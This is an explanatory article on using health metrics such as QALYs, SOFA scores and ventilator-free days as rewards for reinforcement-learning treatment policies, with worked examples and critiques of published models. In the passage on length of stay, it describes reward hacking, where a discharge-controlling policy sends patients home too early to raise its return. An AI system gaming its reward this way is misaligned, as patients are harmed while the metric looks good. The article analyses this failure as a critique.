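# Summary health metrics as training targets for learned clinical decision policies

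## What the metrics are and how a treatment policy learns from them

A summary health metric is a single number that combines several aspects of a patient's health or of how treatment turned out. Health economists add up quality-adjusted life years, which measure time lived but give less weight to time in poor health. Intensive-care doctors score the severity of organ failure, and clinical trial researchers count the days a patient spends alive and off the ventilator. People designed these metrics to describe patients or compare treatments.

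Researchers also need a number to train computers to recommend treatment. The computer learns a policy, a rule that maps what clinicians know about a patient to a treatment choice, by searching for the rule that makes the number as large as possible. Someone has to choose that number, and an existing metric is an obvious candidate because hospitals often record it already and committees have already debated it. But its designers made it for other purposes.

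### One patient, reviewed every four hours

Suppose a 68-year-old woman is in intensive care with sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. A ventilator is breathing for her, and her blood pressure is dangerously low. Every four hours, the team reviews her and sets the rate of intravenous fluid and the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels.

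Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, represents a patient's care as a series of states and actions. The *state* describes the patient at the moment of a review: age, vital signs and laboratory results. An *action* is what the team does next. With five fluid rates and five vasopressor doses, there are 25 possible actions at each review. The policy assigns an action to every state. The same scheme covers other treatments. *Beyond Prediction*, a survey of the field by Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025), lists ventilator settings as another common kind of action.

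After each action her condition changes, a new state arrives at the next review, and the learning system receives a *reward*, which is just a number that the designer has decided how to compute. In the AI Clinician, a sepsis system that Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018, the reward comes only at the end of a patient's course: +100 for survival and −100 for death, as Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, report. What the system maximises is the *return*, the sum of rewards over the whole course with later rewards counting for less:

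*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on are the rewards at successive reviews, and γ, the *discount factor*, usually lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, survival that the system records after eighteen reviews, or three days, adds 100 × 0.99¹⁸, or about 83. Death at that point subtracts about 83, while death after ninety reviews, or fifteen days, subtracts only about 40. The discount factor therefore determines how much worse an early death counts than a later one, even if the designer never considered that question.

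To find a good policy, many methods estimate the return to expect from taking each action in each state and choosing well afterwards. The estimates begin as guesses. The program goes through the recorded steps one at a time, moving the estimate for each state and action towards the reward that followed plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. Over many passes, survival outcomes come to affect the estimates for earlier and earlier reviews, back to the first. The finished policy takes the action with the highest estimate in each state. If the only reward arrives at the end, the program needs data from a great many patients to work out which of eighteen decisions mattered, which is one reason designers add rewards along the way. Perera and colleagues describe the usual mixture as short-term rewards based on severity scores and long-term rewards for survival or recovery.

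Statisticians have studied the same problem under the name of dynamic treatment regimes. Schulte, Tsiatis and colleagues (2014), in *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, define a regime as a list of decision rules, one for each decision point, and the optimal regime as the one that would give the best average outcome if the whole patient population followed it. Because the optimal regime is judged by an average, and patients who look identical in the record get the same treatment, a large gain for one such patient can outweigh a moderate loss for another. The possible futures of a single patient trade off in the same way, since the policy compares risky treatments only by their expected return.

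### Learning from records

Systems for clinical treatment mostly use offline reinforcement learning, which means they learn from recorded decisions and outcomes without trying anything new on patients. They learn this way because a program can safely try a terrible move in a game, but no hospital can let one withhold vasopressors from a patient in shock to see what happens.

This depends on two demanding conditions, which Schulte and colleagues set out. First, the records must contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If a doctor raised the vasopressor dose because a patient's skin was mottled but never recorded the mottling, the higher dose will look more dangerous than it was. A trial that randomises patients at every decision point meets this condition by design, but nobody can verify it from ordinary hospital records. Second, doctors must have given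 each treatment under consideration to some patients with the relevant history.

Riachi and colleagues describe a sepsis example that combined a gap in the records with a badly chosen reward. In 2017 Raghu and colleagues trained a policy whose reward penalised high organ-failure scores and any rise in them. The policy recommended less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients, which its developers attributed to the small number of severe cases in the data. Gottesman and colleagues instead suggested that aggressive treatment always appeared alongside low rewards because doctors had treated nearly all the severe cases aggressively, and those patients had high scores regardless of treatment. The records included no untreated severe patients to show that withholding treatment would have been worse.

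A learner that cannot try treatments and observe the results has no way to correct a misleading reward. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) points out that an offline policy's behaviour therefore depends heavily on its reward. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, call reward design the fundamental bottleneck in clinical applications.

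Developers need to know how good a policy is before anyone follows it, but the records show only how patients fared under their doctors' decisions, which differ from the policy's. Testing the policy on patients would expose them to a rule that might be dangerous. Off-policy evaluation instead uses the recorded decisions to estimate the return the policy would have earned, for instance by giving more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what it recommends. The estimate can be badly wrong where few doctors did so. The return also depends on the reward the designer chose, so a policy can score well even when that reward is a poor one. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a review of what it takes to get from a learned policy to a trusted treatment, Zhao (2026) warns that a good score on a historical dataset is not evidence of better care.

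### Three families of metric

*Preference-weighted measures* put length of life and health on one scale. The best known is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). In *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026) calculate QALYs by multiplying the time spent in each health state by that state's quality weight, then adding up the results. A weight of 1 means full health and 0 means as bad as being dead, so four years at a weight of 0.5 make two QALYs, the same as two years in full health. Some states get negative weights because people regard them as worse than death. The weights come from surveys of people's preferences, usually through a short questionnaire such as the EQ-5D.

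Economists commonly discount future QALYs by about 3% a year. The sepsis example discounts much more steeply. A year contains 2,190 four-hour steps, so at a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward that arrives a year from now counts for less than a billionth of its undiscounted value. Anyone who wants an intensive-care policy to account for life after discharge has to change the discount factor or give the expected future QALYs as a single reward when the patient leaves.

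The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, measures lost years of healthy life, so a policy would minimise it. The total is the sum of years lived with disability and years of life lost. Years lived with disability are years of illness multiplied by a disability weight from 0 (full health) to 1 (equivalent to death). Years of life lost run from the age at death to the end of a reference lifespan. For example, a man who is ill from age 60 until he dies at 70 accrues 7 QALYs over that decade if we assign an invented quality weight of 0.7, and his QALY total stops growing when he dies. With an invented disability weight of 0.2, his ten years of illness contribute 2 DALYs. If the reference table gives a 70-year-old another 18 years, his death adds 18 more, for a total of 20 DALYs.

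QALY and DALY weights measure different things, so Turner and colleagues advise caution about converting between them by subtracting the weight from 1, as some studies do. QALY weights reflect how much people value living in a state, typically in one country. The Global Burden of Disease study maintains the standard DALY weights and applies one set to the whole world. Since the study's 2010 round, those weights have been based on surveys in which respondents read descriptions of two hypothetical people and judge which is healthier, so "preference-weighted" fits the modern DALY only loosely. A Belgian study that mapped one kind of weight onto the other found that they rise and fall together, but not linearly.

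*Physiological severity scores* describe how sick the body is now. The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) gives 0 to 4 points to each of six systems: lungs, circulation, liver, blood clotting, kidneys and brain. The total runs from 0 to 24, and higher is worse. Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025) stress in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* that SOFA was designed to describe organ dysfunction, not to predict who would die, although it turned out to track mortality well. The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) score was designed for prediction from the start. It uses a few blood tests to estimate short-term risk of death, and transplant services use it to rank people waiting for a liver.

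A severity score can change after a system has been trained on it. In 2025 an international group released SOFA-2, a revision of the SOFA score with new thresholds and an updated list of organ-support treatments. In *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2*, Ono, Uchino and colleagues (2026) calculated both scores for 134,528 intensive-care admissions in Japan. Patients matched on the same SOFA-2 total were evidently not equally sick, since 9.0% died in intensive care when the old score was at least two points higher than the new one, compared with 5.0% when it was at least two points lower.

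*Outcome composites* combine death and another outcome into one figure. Ventilator-free days are the standard example in intensive care. *Re-analysis of ventilator-free days (VFD) in acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) studies* (Verghis, McDowell and colleagues, 2023) explains the 28-day version. A patient who comes off the ventilator for good on day 10 and is alive on day 28 scores 18. A patient who dies within the 28 days or is still on the ventilator on day 28 scores 0, so death and slow recovery count as equally bad. In HARP-2, a trial of simvastatin for severe lung injury, the mean was 12.0 days, but the scores bunched at 0 and around 25, and hardly any patient scored near 12. A policy that maximises expected ventilator-free days would be optimising that mean.

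Days alive and out of hospital extend the idea to the period after discharge. *Days alive and out of hospital after burr-hole drainage*, a study of brain surgery patients in England, describes the measure as a single figure combining mortality with length of stay, including readmissions. Analysts disagree about how to score deaths. *Statistical modeling of days alive out-of-hospital* notes that trials often give patients who die a 0, even if they spent time at home first. The modified Rankin Scale, which stroke doctors use, is coarser and grades disability from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (dead). *Days Alive and Out of Hospital as an Outcome Measure* (Donnelly, Hong and colleagues, 2024) compares the two measures after emergency stroke treatment. It notes that counting days has a practical advantage because large administrative databases already hold the information, so nobody has to contact the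 patient.

### Two treatments, three scores

The woman with sepsis described earlier could be treated in two ways. She starts with a SOFA score of 11 (all figures in this example are invented).

Under treatment A, she gets plenty of fluid. Her blood pressure recovers and the team stops the vasopressor within three days, but fluid collects in her lungs and she stays on the ventilator until day 16. Under treatment B, she gets little fluid and the team relies on the vasopressor. Her lungs clear and she comes off the ventilator on day 10, but her kidneys fail and she needs dialysis for the rest of her life.

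At 72 hours under treatment A, she scores 3 for her lungs, 0 for her circulation and 1 for her kidneys. Under treatment B, she scores 2 for her lungs, 3 for her circulation and 3 for her kidneys. Clotting and brain function add 1 point each under both treatments, and her liver is normal. She then lives eight years at a quality weight of 0.75 under A, or five years at 0.6 under B.

| Metric | Treatment A | Treatment B | Better result |
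|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA score at 72 hours (lower is better) | 6 | 10 | A |
| Ventilator-free days at day 28 | 12 | 18 | B |
| QALYs, undiscounted | 6.0 | 3.0 | A |

Ventilator-free days favour B because they don't measure kidney function. SOFA and QALYs both favour A, but their agreement is partly luck. If the long spell on the ventilator under A left her so weak that her quality weight was 0.3, A would yield 2.4 QALYs, fewer than B, but her SOFA score at 72 hours would not change. Only SOFA would then favour A. A learning system trained on many patients like her would recommend A or B depending on which metric in the table its designer chose as the reward.

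### Describing, comparing and maximising

Health agencies use metrics to describe populations, so a small error in the weights makes the description slightly inaccurate. Turner and colleagues cite an English study that put life expectancy at birth at 83.33 years for women and 79.67 for men. After adjustment for quality of life, the gap almost disappeared, with 68.24 years for women and 68.21 for men. *Differences across the lifespan between females and males*, which draws on the Global Burden of Disease study for 2021, uses DALYs to compare how much health men and women lose to the leading causes of disease.

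Metrics also help people choose between treatments. A trial might compare two drugs on ventilator-free days, or a reimbursement agency might ask how many QALYs a new drug adds for its price. Errors matter more here, because a badly chosen weight in the metric can deny patients a good drug. But the drugs exist before anyone applies the metric, and there are usually only a few. A company can pick the endpoint that makes its product look best, which is a real problem, but the endpoint wasn't used to produce the treatment decisions being compared.

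A learning system uses the metric to produce treatment decisions. With 25 possible actions at each of eighteen reviews, there are about 10²⁵ possible sequences of treatment for the first three days alone, and the system searches for the policy that scores highest. A policy can score highly because patients do well, or because it leads to situations where the metric does not match the patient's welfare, meaning how well her life goes for her. The search selects for high scores without distinguishing between these reasons. This is called optimisation pressure, and of the three uses of the metric, only this last one creates it.

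Length of hospital stay can be less reliable as a reward than as a trial outcome. In a trial of two surgical techniques where the same ward staff discharge everyone by the same rules, a shorter stay is decent evidence of a better recovery. But a policy that controls discharge and is rewarded for short stays can raise its return by sending people home too early, a danger that Zhao points out. The reward is then a poor proxy for recovery, and increasing it while recovery gets worse is called reward hacking. Counting readmissions would catch some of those patients but miss those who got worse at home and were not readmitted.

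## The case for quality-adjusted life years as the reward

A reward for short hospital stays is flawed because it ignores what happens to patients at home. QALYs include that time, so the total falls if a patient is sent home too early and spends a month in bed. QALYs also fit the mathematics of reinforcement learning almost unchanged.

### A QALY total has the form of a return

Divide a patient's remaining life into periods of Δ years each. If her health in period *t* has the quality weight *q*ₜ, that period adds *q*ₜ × Δ QALYs, and this product can serve as the reward. Death needs no special rule, because every period after it pays zero. The annual discount rate *d* fixes the discount factor:

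γ = 1 / (1 + *d*)^Δ

The return is then the patient's discounted QALY total:

*G* = *q*₀Δ + γ*q*₁Δ + γ²*q*₂Δ + …

For a drug with side effects, the designer subtracts a small amount from the reward in each period when the patient takes it. A policy that maximises the expected return then maximises expected QALYs, and the learning methods from the sepsis example still work.

With QALYs as the reward, the designer can no longer choose the discount factor γ freely. At a discount rate of 3.5% a year, γ has to be 0.966 for yearly decisions, 0.991 for quarterly ones and 0.999984 for reviews every four hours. The AI Clinician subtracts 100 points for any death, whereas under a QALY reward a death lowers the return by the QALYs the patient would otherwise have gained, which might be thirty or one. If the patient's health state has a negative weight, dying sooner raises the return.

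Suppose treatment A would give a patient five years at a quality weight of 0.80, and treatment B would give her seven years at 0.55. The table shows the sum of the yearly rewards for each treatment, with the first year counted at full value. The last row repeats treatment B with a slightly higher weight.

| Treatment | No discounting | 1.5% a year | 3.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 5 years at 0.80 | 4.00 | 3.88 | 3.74 |
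| B: 7 years at 0.55 | 3.85 | 3.68 | 3.48 |
| B with a weight of 0.58 | 4.06 | 3.88 | 3.67 |

A policy that maximises QALYs recommends A, and one that maximises survival recommends B. Discounting at 3.5% widens A's lead from 0.15 to 0.26 QALYs, because B's advantage comes in the sixth and seventh years, which count for 84% and 81% of their full value. But the ranking is sensitive to the quality weight and the discount rate. If B's weight were 0.58, B would win without discounting, tie at 1.5% and lose at 3.5%.

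Both rates are in official use. NICE, which judges whether medicines are worth their price to the National Health Service in England, normally discounts costs and health effects at 3.5%. It allows 1.5% in exceptional cases, mainly for potentially curative treatments, as Maloney and Afentou describe in *Determinants of the Acceptance of the NICE Non-Reference Case 1.5% Discount Rate*. The UK Treasury cut its standard rate from 3.5% to 3% in autumn 2026. Freeman and Groom, in *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review*, had advised using 3% for all public projects, including health, unless the Treasury grants an exemption.

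Economists disagree about whether to discount health like money. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a roundtable from November 2026, Hayden Holmes points out that nobody can save or trade health, and suggests that many people would accept slightly worse health now to be healthier later. Holmes offers a choice between ten years at a quality weight of 0.8 and five years at 1 followed by five at 0.3. The first option yields 8 QALYs and the second 6.5. The second would come out ahead only if the discount rate exceeded 20% a year, so no ordinary discount rate can represent the preferences of someone who chooses it.

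### The argument in five premises

A defender of QALYs could put the argument this way:

1. Preferences over lives add up over time. The value of a life course is the sum of the values of its parts, so a year at 0.8 contributes the same amount whatever came before it and whatever follows, apart from discounting. People's actual choices sometimes violate this.
2. The quality weights measure what matters to patients. They come from surveys of people's preferences, so pain, disability and side effects count for as much as people say they should, and neither a programmer nor a doctor has to guess.
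3. The metric still tracks benefit when a policy maximises it. QALYs cover both length and quality of life until death, which leaves few ways to raise the total except by making lives longer or better.
4. Summing across patients is fair. A QALY counts the same whoever gains it, so nobody's health counts extra because they are rich or well connected. Disability advocates dispute this, since a year of a disabled person's life can earn less.
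5. The data can identify which policy yields more QALYs. Hospital records, or models that researchers fit to them, contain enough information to rank the policies under consideration.

If all five premises hold, developers should train clinical policies to maximise expected discounted QALYs.

Parts of this case have plenty of precedent in health policy, where QALYs are among the most common criteria, as Mason (2012) notes in *Markov Decision Processes and Approximate Dynamic Programming Methods for Optimal Treatment Design*. An agency that compares drugs by QALYs already assumes that life years can be added together, that the weights are sound and that summing is fair. But it doesn't search for the highest-scoring policy, and it often has evidence from a randomised trial of the drug. Decades of use in health policy therefore lend little support to the claims about optimisation and data.

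Some failed premises are easier to repair than others. If the weight for chronic pain is wrong, someone can correct it and retrain the policy. But changing the weights can't make up for missing evidence. Raghu and colleagues' sepsis data, for example, include no severe patients who went untreated.

### Every other reward contains weights too

A defender of QALYs can concede that they have faults and still argue that the alternatives are worse. Even maximising years of life involves a value judgement, because it amounts to maximising QALYs with every living state weighted at 1. It treats five years of constant pain as equal to five years in good health. Ventilator-free days count a day on a ventilator the same as a day dead. Any reward that combines more than one outcome has to trade them off, and on this view it is better to write the trade-off down where patients and doctors can object to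 it.

Mason's dissertation shows how much a hidden weight can matter. It models 40-year-olds newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. Once a year, the policy decides whether to start any of six kinds of drug for blood pressure or cholesterol, which the patient then takes for life. Mason solved the model for two objectives. In the first, each year before a patient's first stroke or heart event earns a full reward, and every later year earns nothing. This matches the common medical goal of postponing the first event, but taken literally, the objective makes surviving a stroke no better than dying of it. The second objective uses QALYs, so each year lived after a stroke keeps 79% of its value, and each year after a heart event keeps 93%.

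With a year of full health valued at $100,000 under both objectives, the objective of delaying the first event puts every patient on four drugs by age 45. Under the QALY objective, patients start their first drug, a statin, between ages 40 and 66, and some start their last at 98. The weight on life after a stroke explains only part of this difference, because the QALY objective also counts the burden of taking pills and the cost of treating strokes and heart events. Still, few doctors who endorse delaying the first event would give the years after it zero weight if asked directly.

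This comparison is a good argument for explicit weights, but it doesn't show that those weights should come from a national survey. A clinic could ask its own patients instead. Hospitals already record deaths, which gives survival one advantage over QALYs. A designer might reasonably prefer a crude reward that the data can support to a better one that depends on guesswork.

### Policies that already maximise QALYs

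Researchers have built several treatment policies around QALYs, so far using modelled patients and borrowed or invented weights. Most of this work uses a Markov decision process, the same scheme of states, actions and rewards as in the sepsis example, with a probability for each possible move between states.

The states in Mason's model combine blood pressure, two cholesterol measures, past strokes and heart events, and current drugs. Mason used the records of 663 Mayo Clinic patients to estimate how blood pressure and cholesterol change, and took the risks of stroke and heart disease from equations others had fitted to a large British cohort. The quality weights came from published studies. Besides the reductions after a stroke or heart event, the model subtracts 0.003 quality-adjusted life years for each year on a statin and 0.005 for each year on a blood-pressure drug, equivalent to about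 one and two days of full health.

When Mason valued a QALY so highly that costs hardly mattered, the best policy gained about 40,600 more QALYs than the US guidelines of the time across one year's newly diagnosed patients, and it cost $1.4 billion less. The additional QALYs were about 2% of what the guidelines themselves gain over no treatment. For an average woman, the modeled gain was 0.072 QALYs, or about 26 days in full health. Thirty years on a statin subtracted more than that, 0.09 QALYs before discounting, so the estimated benefit depends on the accuracy of some very small weights.

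The model also uses a drug's effect on blood pressure and cholesterol to estimate how well it prevents strokes and heart events. Mason acknowledges that this may be a limitation, especially for fibrates, which improve cholesterol but may not prevent heart disease. An error of this kind would distort the policy even if every quality weight were correct.

A more recent system learns its policy from simulated patient histories. In *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Marrero (2026) studied blood-pressure treatment for Black and White Americans aged 50 to 54 with no history of heart attack or stroke. Their patients came from a national health survey and represent about 16.7 million people. Each year the policy picks one of 21 treatment intensities, from no drugs to five, with each drug at a half or standard dose. The reward is the quality weight of the patient's health condition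 minus a medication penalty of 0.001 for a half dose and 0.002 for a standard dose. The discount factor is 0.97 a year. The quality weights come from an earlier cost-effectiveness study of statins, and the penalties come from earlier models of blood-pressure treatment.

Chen and Marrero's algorithm estimates the whole range of QALY totals that might follow a treatment, while standard methods estimate only the average. It sorts patients into three groups by cardiovascular risk and pulls each patient's estimates towards those of the best-placed patient in the group. For the worst-placed patient in the high-risk group, they report 19.37 QALYs, compared with 17.06 without this pull and 11.98 under Q-learning, a simple older method. All three methods used the same reward. If these figures are right, the choice of algorithm can matter as much as the choice of reward.

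The figures are questionable, though. Chen and Marrero describe them as discounted, and their best-placed low-risk patient reaches 32.35 QALYs. At a discount factor of 0.97, a person who lived forever in perfect health would accumulate only 33.3, and someone in their early fifties would need about 116 more years of perfect health to reach 32.35. Either the totals are not discounted or the algorithm's estimates are far too high. Overestimation is a particular worry here because the method adjusts one patient's estimates to resemble a luckier patient's, which can raise them without any change in the patient's prospects. Chen and Marrero caution that the learned estimates the method adjusts may contain errors when there are few histories to learn from, and that any mistakes in the simulator carry over into the policy.

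The third example concerns the dosing of CDK4/6 inhibitors, a newer class of drugs, in older people with breast cancer. In *From mechanistic models to artificial intelligence*, Karampelesis, Denazis and colleagues (2026) studied when to give a full dose and when to give a reduced one. They based their design on the IMPORTANT trial, which randomises frail patients between the two doses, but used only synthetic data, which they generated for 500 patients aged 71 to 95 with up to 40 quarterly visits each. The model has eight states, which combine fitness (fit or frail), clinical test result (favourable or unfavourable) and dose (full or reduced). The discount factor is about 0.992 per quarter, equivalent to a discount rate of roughly 3% a year.

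To set each quality weight, the program draws a random number between 0.6 and 0.9 for a fit patient or between 0.4 and 0.7 for a frail one, adds noise, and subtracts 0.015 for each year of age above 75. A 95-year-old therefore loses 0.30 for age alone. The policy that maximises QALYs keeps fit patients on their current dose until they show signs of frailty, and alternates frail patients between the full and reduced doses. In simulation, it beat keeping either dose constant.

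That result was close to inevitable, because Karampelesis and colleagues had programmed full doses to make patients frail and frailty to lower the quality weight. They present the model as a proof of concept, not a guide to treatment, and plan to replace the synthetic data with observations from the trial. They will also need to add death, which is not one of the model's eight states. Without it, the policy maximises quality of life over time but can't account for trade-offs between a longer life and a better one, which are the main reason for using QALYs.

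### Putting a price on a QALY

A health service with a fixed budget also has to consider cost, because money it spends on one patient is unavailable for others. Economists combine the two in a quantity called net monetary benefit:

net monetary benefit = λ × QALYs − cost

The threshold λ is the most that the payer will spend to gain one QALY. Net monetary benefit can also be written as a return, where the reward for each period is λ times the QALYs gained minus the money spent. With a very high threshold, the policy maximises QALYs and ignores cost. With a threshold of zero, it would minimise spending and could favour letting patients die, because death ends spending on their care.

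In the earlier comparison of treatments A and B, A gains 0.258 more QALYs at a 3.5% discount rate. If A also costs £8,000 more (an invented figure), each extra QALY costs about £31,000. At a threshold of £25,000 per QALY, the policy recommends B because A's gain is worth £6,450, less than the extra £8,000, but at £35,000 the gain is worth about £9,000 and the policy recommends A.

NICE now uses those two thresholds as the ends of its range for standard appraisals of new medicines and other technologies. Until April 2026 the range was £20,000 to £30,000. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains how committees applied the old range. A medicine had to cost less than £20,000 per QALY for a straightforward recommendation. Between £20,000 and £30,000, the committee also considered factors such as uncertainty and how innovative the drug was, and above £30,000 it judged the medicine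 not cost-effective. NICE expects the increase to let it recommend three to five more medicines a year than the 70 or so it already recommends.

A reward function needs a single number, whereas a committee can apply judgement within a range. The right number also depends on the disease, since NICE accepts £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for treatments of ultra-rare conditions. It can also change for reasons unrelated to patients. The government decided to raise the standard range, and NICE lists support for the life sciences sector and the wider economy among the aims. In the example above, a policy trained on the old upper limit of £30,000 would recommend B, while one trained on the new upper limit would recommend A, even though the patient and treatments are the same.

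In Mason's model, the best policy at a threshold of $100,000 per QALY, a common figure in American studies, gave both men and women fewer QALYs than the US guidelines did. Across a year's newly diagnosed patients, it lost about 44,700 QALYs and saved $7.4 billion, or roughly $165,000 for each QALY lost. This is a success by the standard of net monetary benefit, because each lost QALY saved more than $100,000. A patient or doctor who assumed that the policy recommended whatever was best for the patient would be mistaken.

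Other researchers have trained rules directly on net monetary benefit. In *An Efficient Approach for Optimizing the Cost-effective Individualized Treatment Rule*, Xu, Greene and colleagues (2022) asked which patients should receive intensive blood-pressure treatment, which aims for a systolic pressure below 120 instead of the usual 140. They simulated 15 years of survival and costs for 10,000 patients sampled from SPRINT, a large American trial. For each patient, they estimated how much intensive treatment would raise or lower net monetary benefit. They then trained a collection of decision trees to predict who would benefit, penalizing mistakes more heavily for patients who had more to gain or lose. They measured health in years of life, without adjusting for quality, but they expect the method to extend easily to QALYs.

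The rule recommended intensive treatment for 69% of patients at $50,000 per year of life and for 74% at $100,000. It outperformed treating everyone intensively by an average of only $954 per patient at the lower threshold, or the value of about one week of life. At the higher threshold the advantage was $821, while the 95% confidence interval for the rule's average benefit was about $15,000 wide. Because the advantages are so small, a modest change in how the health term values a year of life could change which patients the rule selects.

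Policy designers can also avoid setting a threshold in advance. Van der Zwan (2021), in *Personalizing Stool-based Screening of Colorectal Cancer Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, treated QALYs and costs as separate objectives in screening for bowel cancer. The Dutch programme sends everyone aged 55 to 75 a stool test every two years, and Van der Zwan's policies vary the schedule by age and the amount of blood in earlier samples. The aim was to find every policy whose QALYs could not be increased without raising costs. One of the two algorithms failed. The other found schedules that gained more QALYs at lower cost than the current programme, although most of the schedules it found were not optimal. Health officials would still have to choose among the good ones, but they could see what each additional QALY costs before deciding how much to pay.

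## What adding up life years assumes about preferences

Any reward built from QALYs, whether or not they are priced, relies on the first premise, that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its parts. Economists have worked out which preferences a person must have for this to be true of her own life, and have asked people questions to test whether they have those preferences.

### Four conditions on a patient's choices

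In *Utility Functions for Life Years and Health Status*, Pliskin, Shepard and Weinstein (1980) were interested in heart and kidney disease, where the best treatment can depend on how a patient trades length of life against health. They used expected utility theory, in which a person gives every outcome a value and chooses the option with the highest average value. For a patient whose health stays the same until death, economists usually derive QALYs from three conditions on the patient's preferences that go back to this work.

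*Utility independence* means that attitudes to gambles over health don't depend on how long the patient will live, and attitudes to gambles over length of life don't depend on the patient's health. Suppose a woman with a painful hip is offered an operation that will probably cure the pain but has a one in ten chance of leaving her unable to walk. If she would accept it with twenty years to live, the assumption implies that she would also accept it with two.

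*Constant proportional trade-off* means that patients would give up the same share of their remaining life for the same improvement in health, however long they have left. Under this assumption, a man who would give up two of his last ten years to be rid of angina would also give up four of his last twenty, or about ten weeks of his last year.

*Risk neutrality over life years* means that only the average length of life matters, so an even chance of living two years or twelve is as good as living seven years for certain.

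When health changes over time, economists add a fourth condition, *additivity across periods*, which is the same as the first premise. It requires that a year on dialysis count the same whether a successful transplant or death follows it.

Bleichrodt, Wakker and Johannesson (1997), in *Characterizing QALYs by Risk Neutrality*, showed that the list for constant health is longer than it needs to be. If a patient is risk neutral, the value of living *T* years in health state *Q* is a straight line in *T*:

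*U*(*Q*, *T*) = *C*(*Q*) + *V*(*Q*) × *T*

Zero years in one health state are the same as zero years in any other, so all the lines start at the same height. *C* is therefore a constant, and dropping it doesn't change the patient's choices. This leaves *V*(*Q*) × *T*, a quality weight times a length of life. Utility independence and constant proportional trade-off then follow, so for constant health the main assumption in question is risk neutrality. Bleichrodt and colleagues concluded from earlier experiments that people are generally not risk neutral, and that QALYs can at best approximate their preferences.

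### Five certain years or a gamble

Suppose a patient can choose between five more years in full health for certain and a treatment with an even chance of eleven such years or immediate death. The treatment gives 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.5 QALYs on average, against 5 for the certain five years. A policy that maximises undiscounted QALYs therefore recommends the treatment, and the same holds if the years in both options have any other positive quality weight, because the weight multiplies both totals.

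Patients with operable lung cancer once faced a less extreme version of this choice. Surgery could offer a longer life expectancy than radiotherapy, but some patients would die from the operation. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed these patients and found them quite averse to risking immediate death. When the researchers combined these attitudes with survival data, radiotherapy looked like the better plan for several of the patients.

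Discounting makes a QALY maximiser more cautious, as Bleichrodt and colleagues point out, because the gamble's extra years come late. With the first year at full value, the gamble still scores higher at 3% a year, by 4.77 to 4.72, but scores lower at 3.5%, by 4.66 to 4.67. A cut in the official rate like the UK Treasury's in 2026 would therefore be enough to switch this patient to the riskier treatment. If the good outcome were twelve years instead of eleven, the gamble would score higher at 3.5% too. The discount rate here affects how much risk the maximiser accepts as well as how it values later years, though nobody chose the rate to represent how patients feel about dying on the operating table.

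### When any preference can become a reward

A similar question about additivity arises in reinforcement learning. Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) identified the conditions that make it true. They start from preferences over histories (complete sequences of observations and actions) and over lotteries between histories.

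Four of their five conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility:

- *Completeness*: the patient can rank any two options or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: her preferences don't go round in circles.
- *Independence*: if she prefers A to B, she still does when both carry the same added chance of C.
- *Continuity*: if she ranks A above B and B above C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

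The fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*, is new. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether a patient lives ten more years or one, and before the toss she can add one good year to the start of either future. Without discounting, the condition requires that she not care which future gets the year. A cautious patient would add it to the short future to avoid ending up with very little. The condition therefore excludes risk aversion over the total as well as preferences about the order of events.

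Bowling and colleagues proved that a reward depending only on the latest step can represent a preference if and only if all five conditions hold. The QALY conditions match them closely:

| Condition for QALYs | Counterpart for step rewards |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | The four standard axioms |
| Zero years are worth the same in every health state | There is only one empty history, with a value of zero |
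| Additivity across periods | Temporal γ-indifference |
| Risk neutrality over life years | Follows if a health state earns the same reward every year and nothing is discounted |

The main difference is that a step reward can depend on anything in the state, while QALYs depend only on health. If a designer replaces QALYs with a reward based on daily organ-failure scores because patients care about the order of events, the same problem remains, since the new reward is also added up over time.

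Completeness also assumes that people can compare any two outcomes. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to reject goals that people cannot compare or measure on a common scale. A man with throat cancer might be unable to rank keeping his voice against living longer, but a reward function ranks them anyway. Being unable to rank them is different from being indifferent, because an indifferent person would choose whichever option added an extra week of life.

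Step rewards cannot always express goals about patterns of treatment. Suppose a hospital wants patients who get two infections to receive a different antibiotic each time, and doesn't mind which comes first. If the state contains only whether this is the first or second infection, no step reward can make those two policies the only best ones. For A-then-B and B-then-A both to be best, each drug must earn the maximum at each infection, so A-then-A is equally good. The hospital can fix this by including the first drug in the state. The example follows a proof by Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They also generated random sets of acceptable policies for small artificial environments, and in nearly every configuration some of the sets had no matching reward.

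### What people say they prefer

*The QALY model and individual preferences for health states and health profiles* (Tsuchiya and Dolan, 2005) reviewed the experiments up to 2002. It found 20 studies with data. Many had fewer than 100 participants, most of them students or patients.

Several of these studies tested whether the order of health states matters. Richardson and colleagues asked 63 women without breast cancer to value three stages of the disease separately, and then to value a life that worsened through all three until death. Adding up the separate stages gave 30–50% more QALYs than the women's own valuation of the whole. The researchers suggested that knowing about a future death lowers the value of the earlier years. Krabbe and Bonsel asked 104 students about ten-year periods that began well and ended badly, or the reverse. With a 5% discount rate, about two-thirds of the answers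 fitted the additive model. Most of the other answers favoured periods that ended well.

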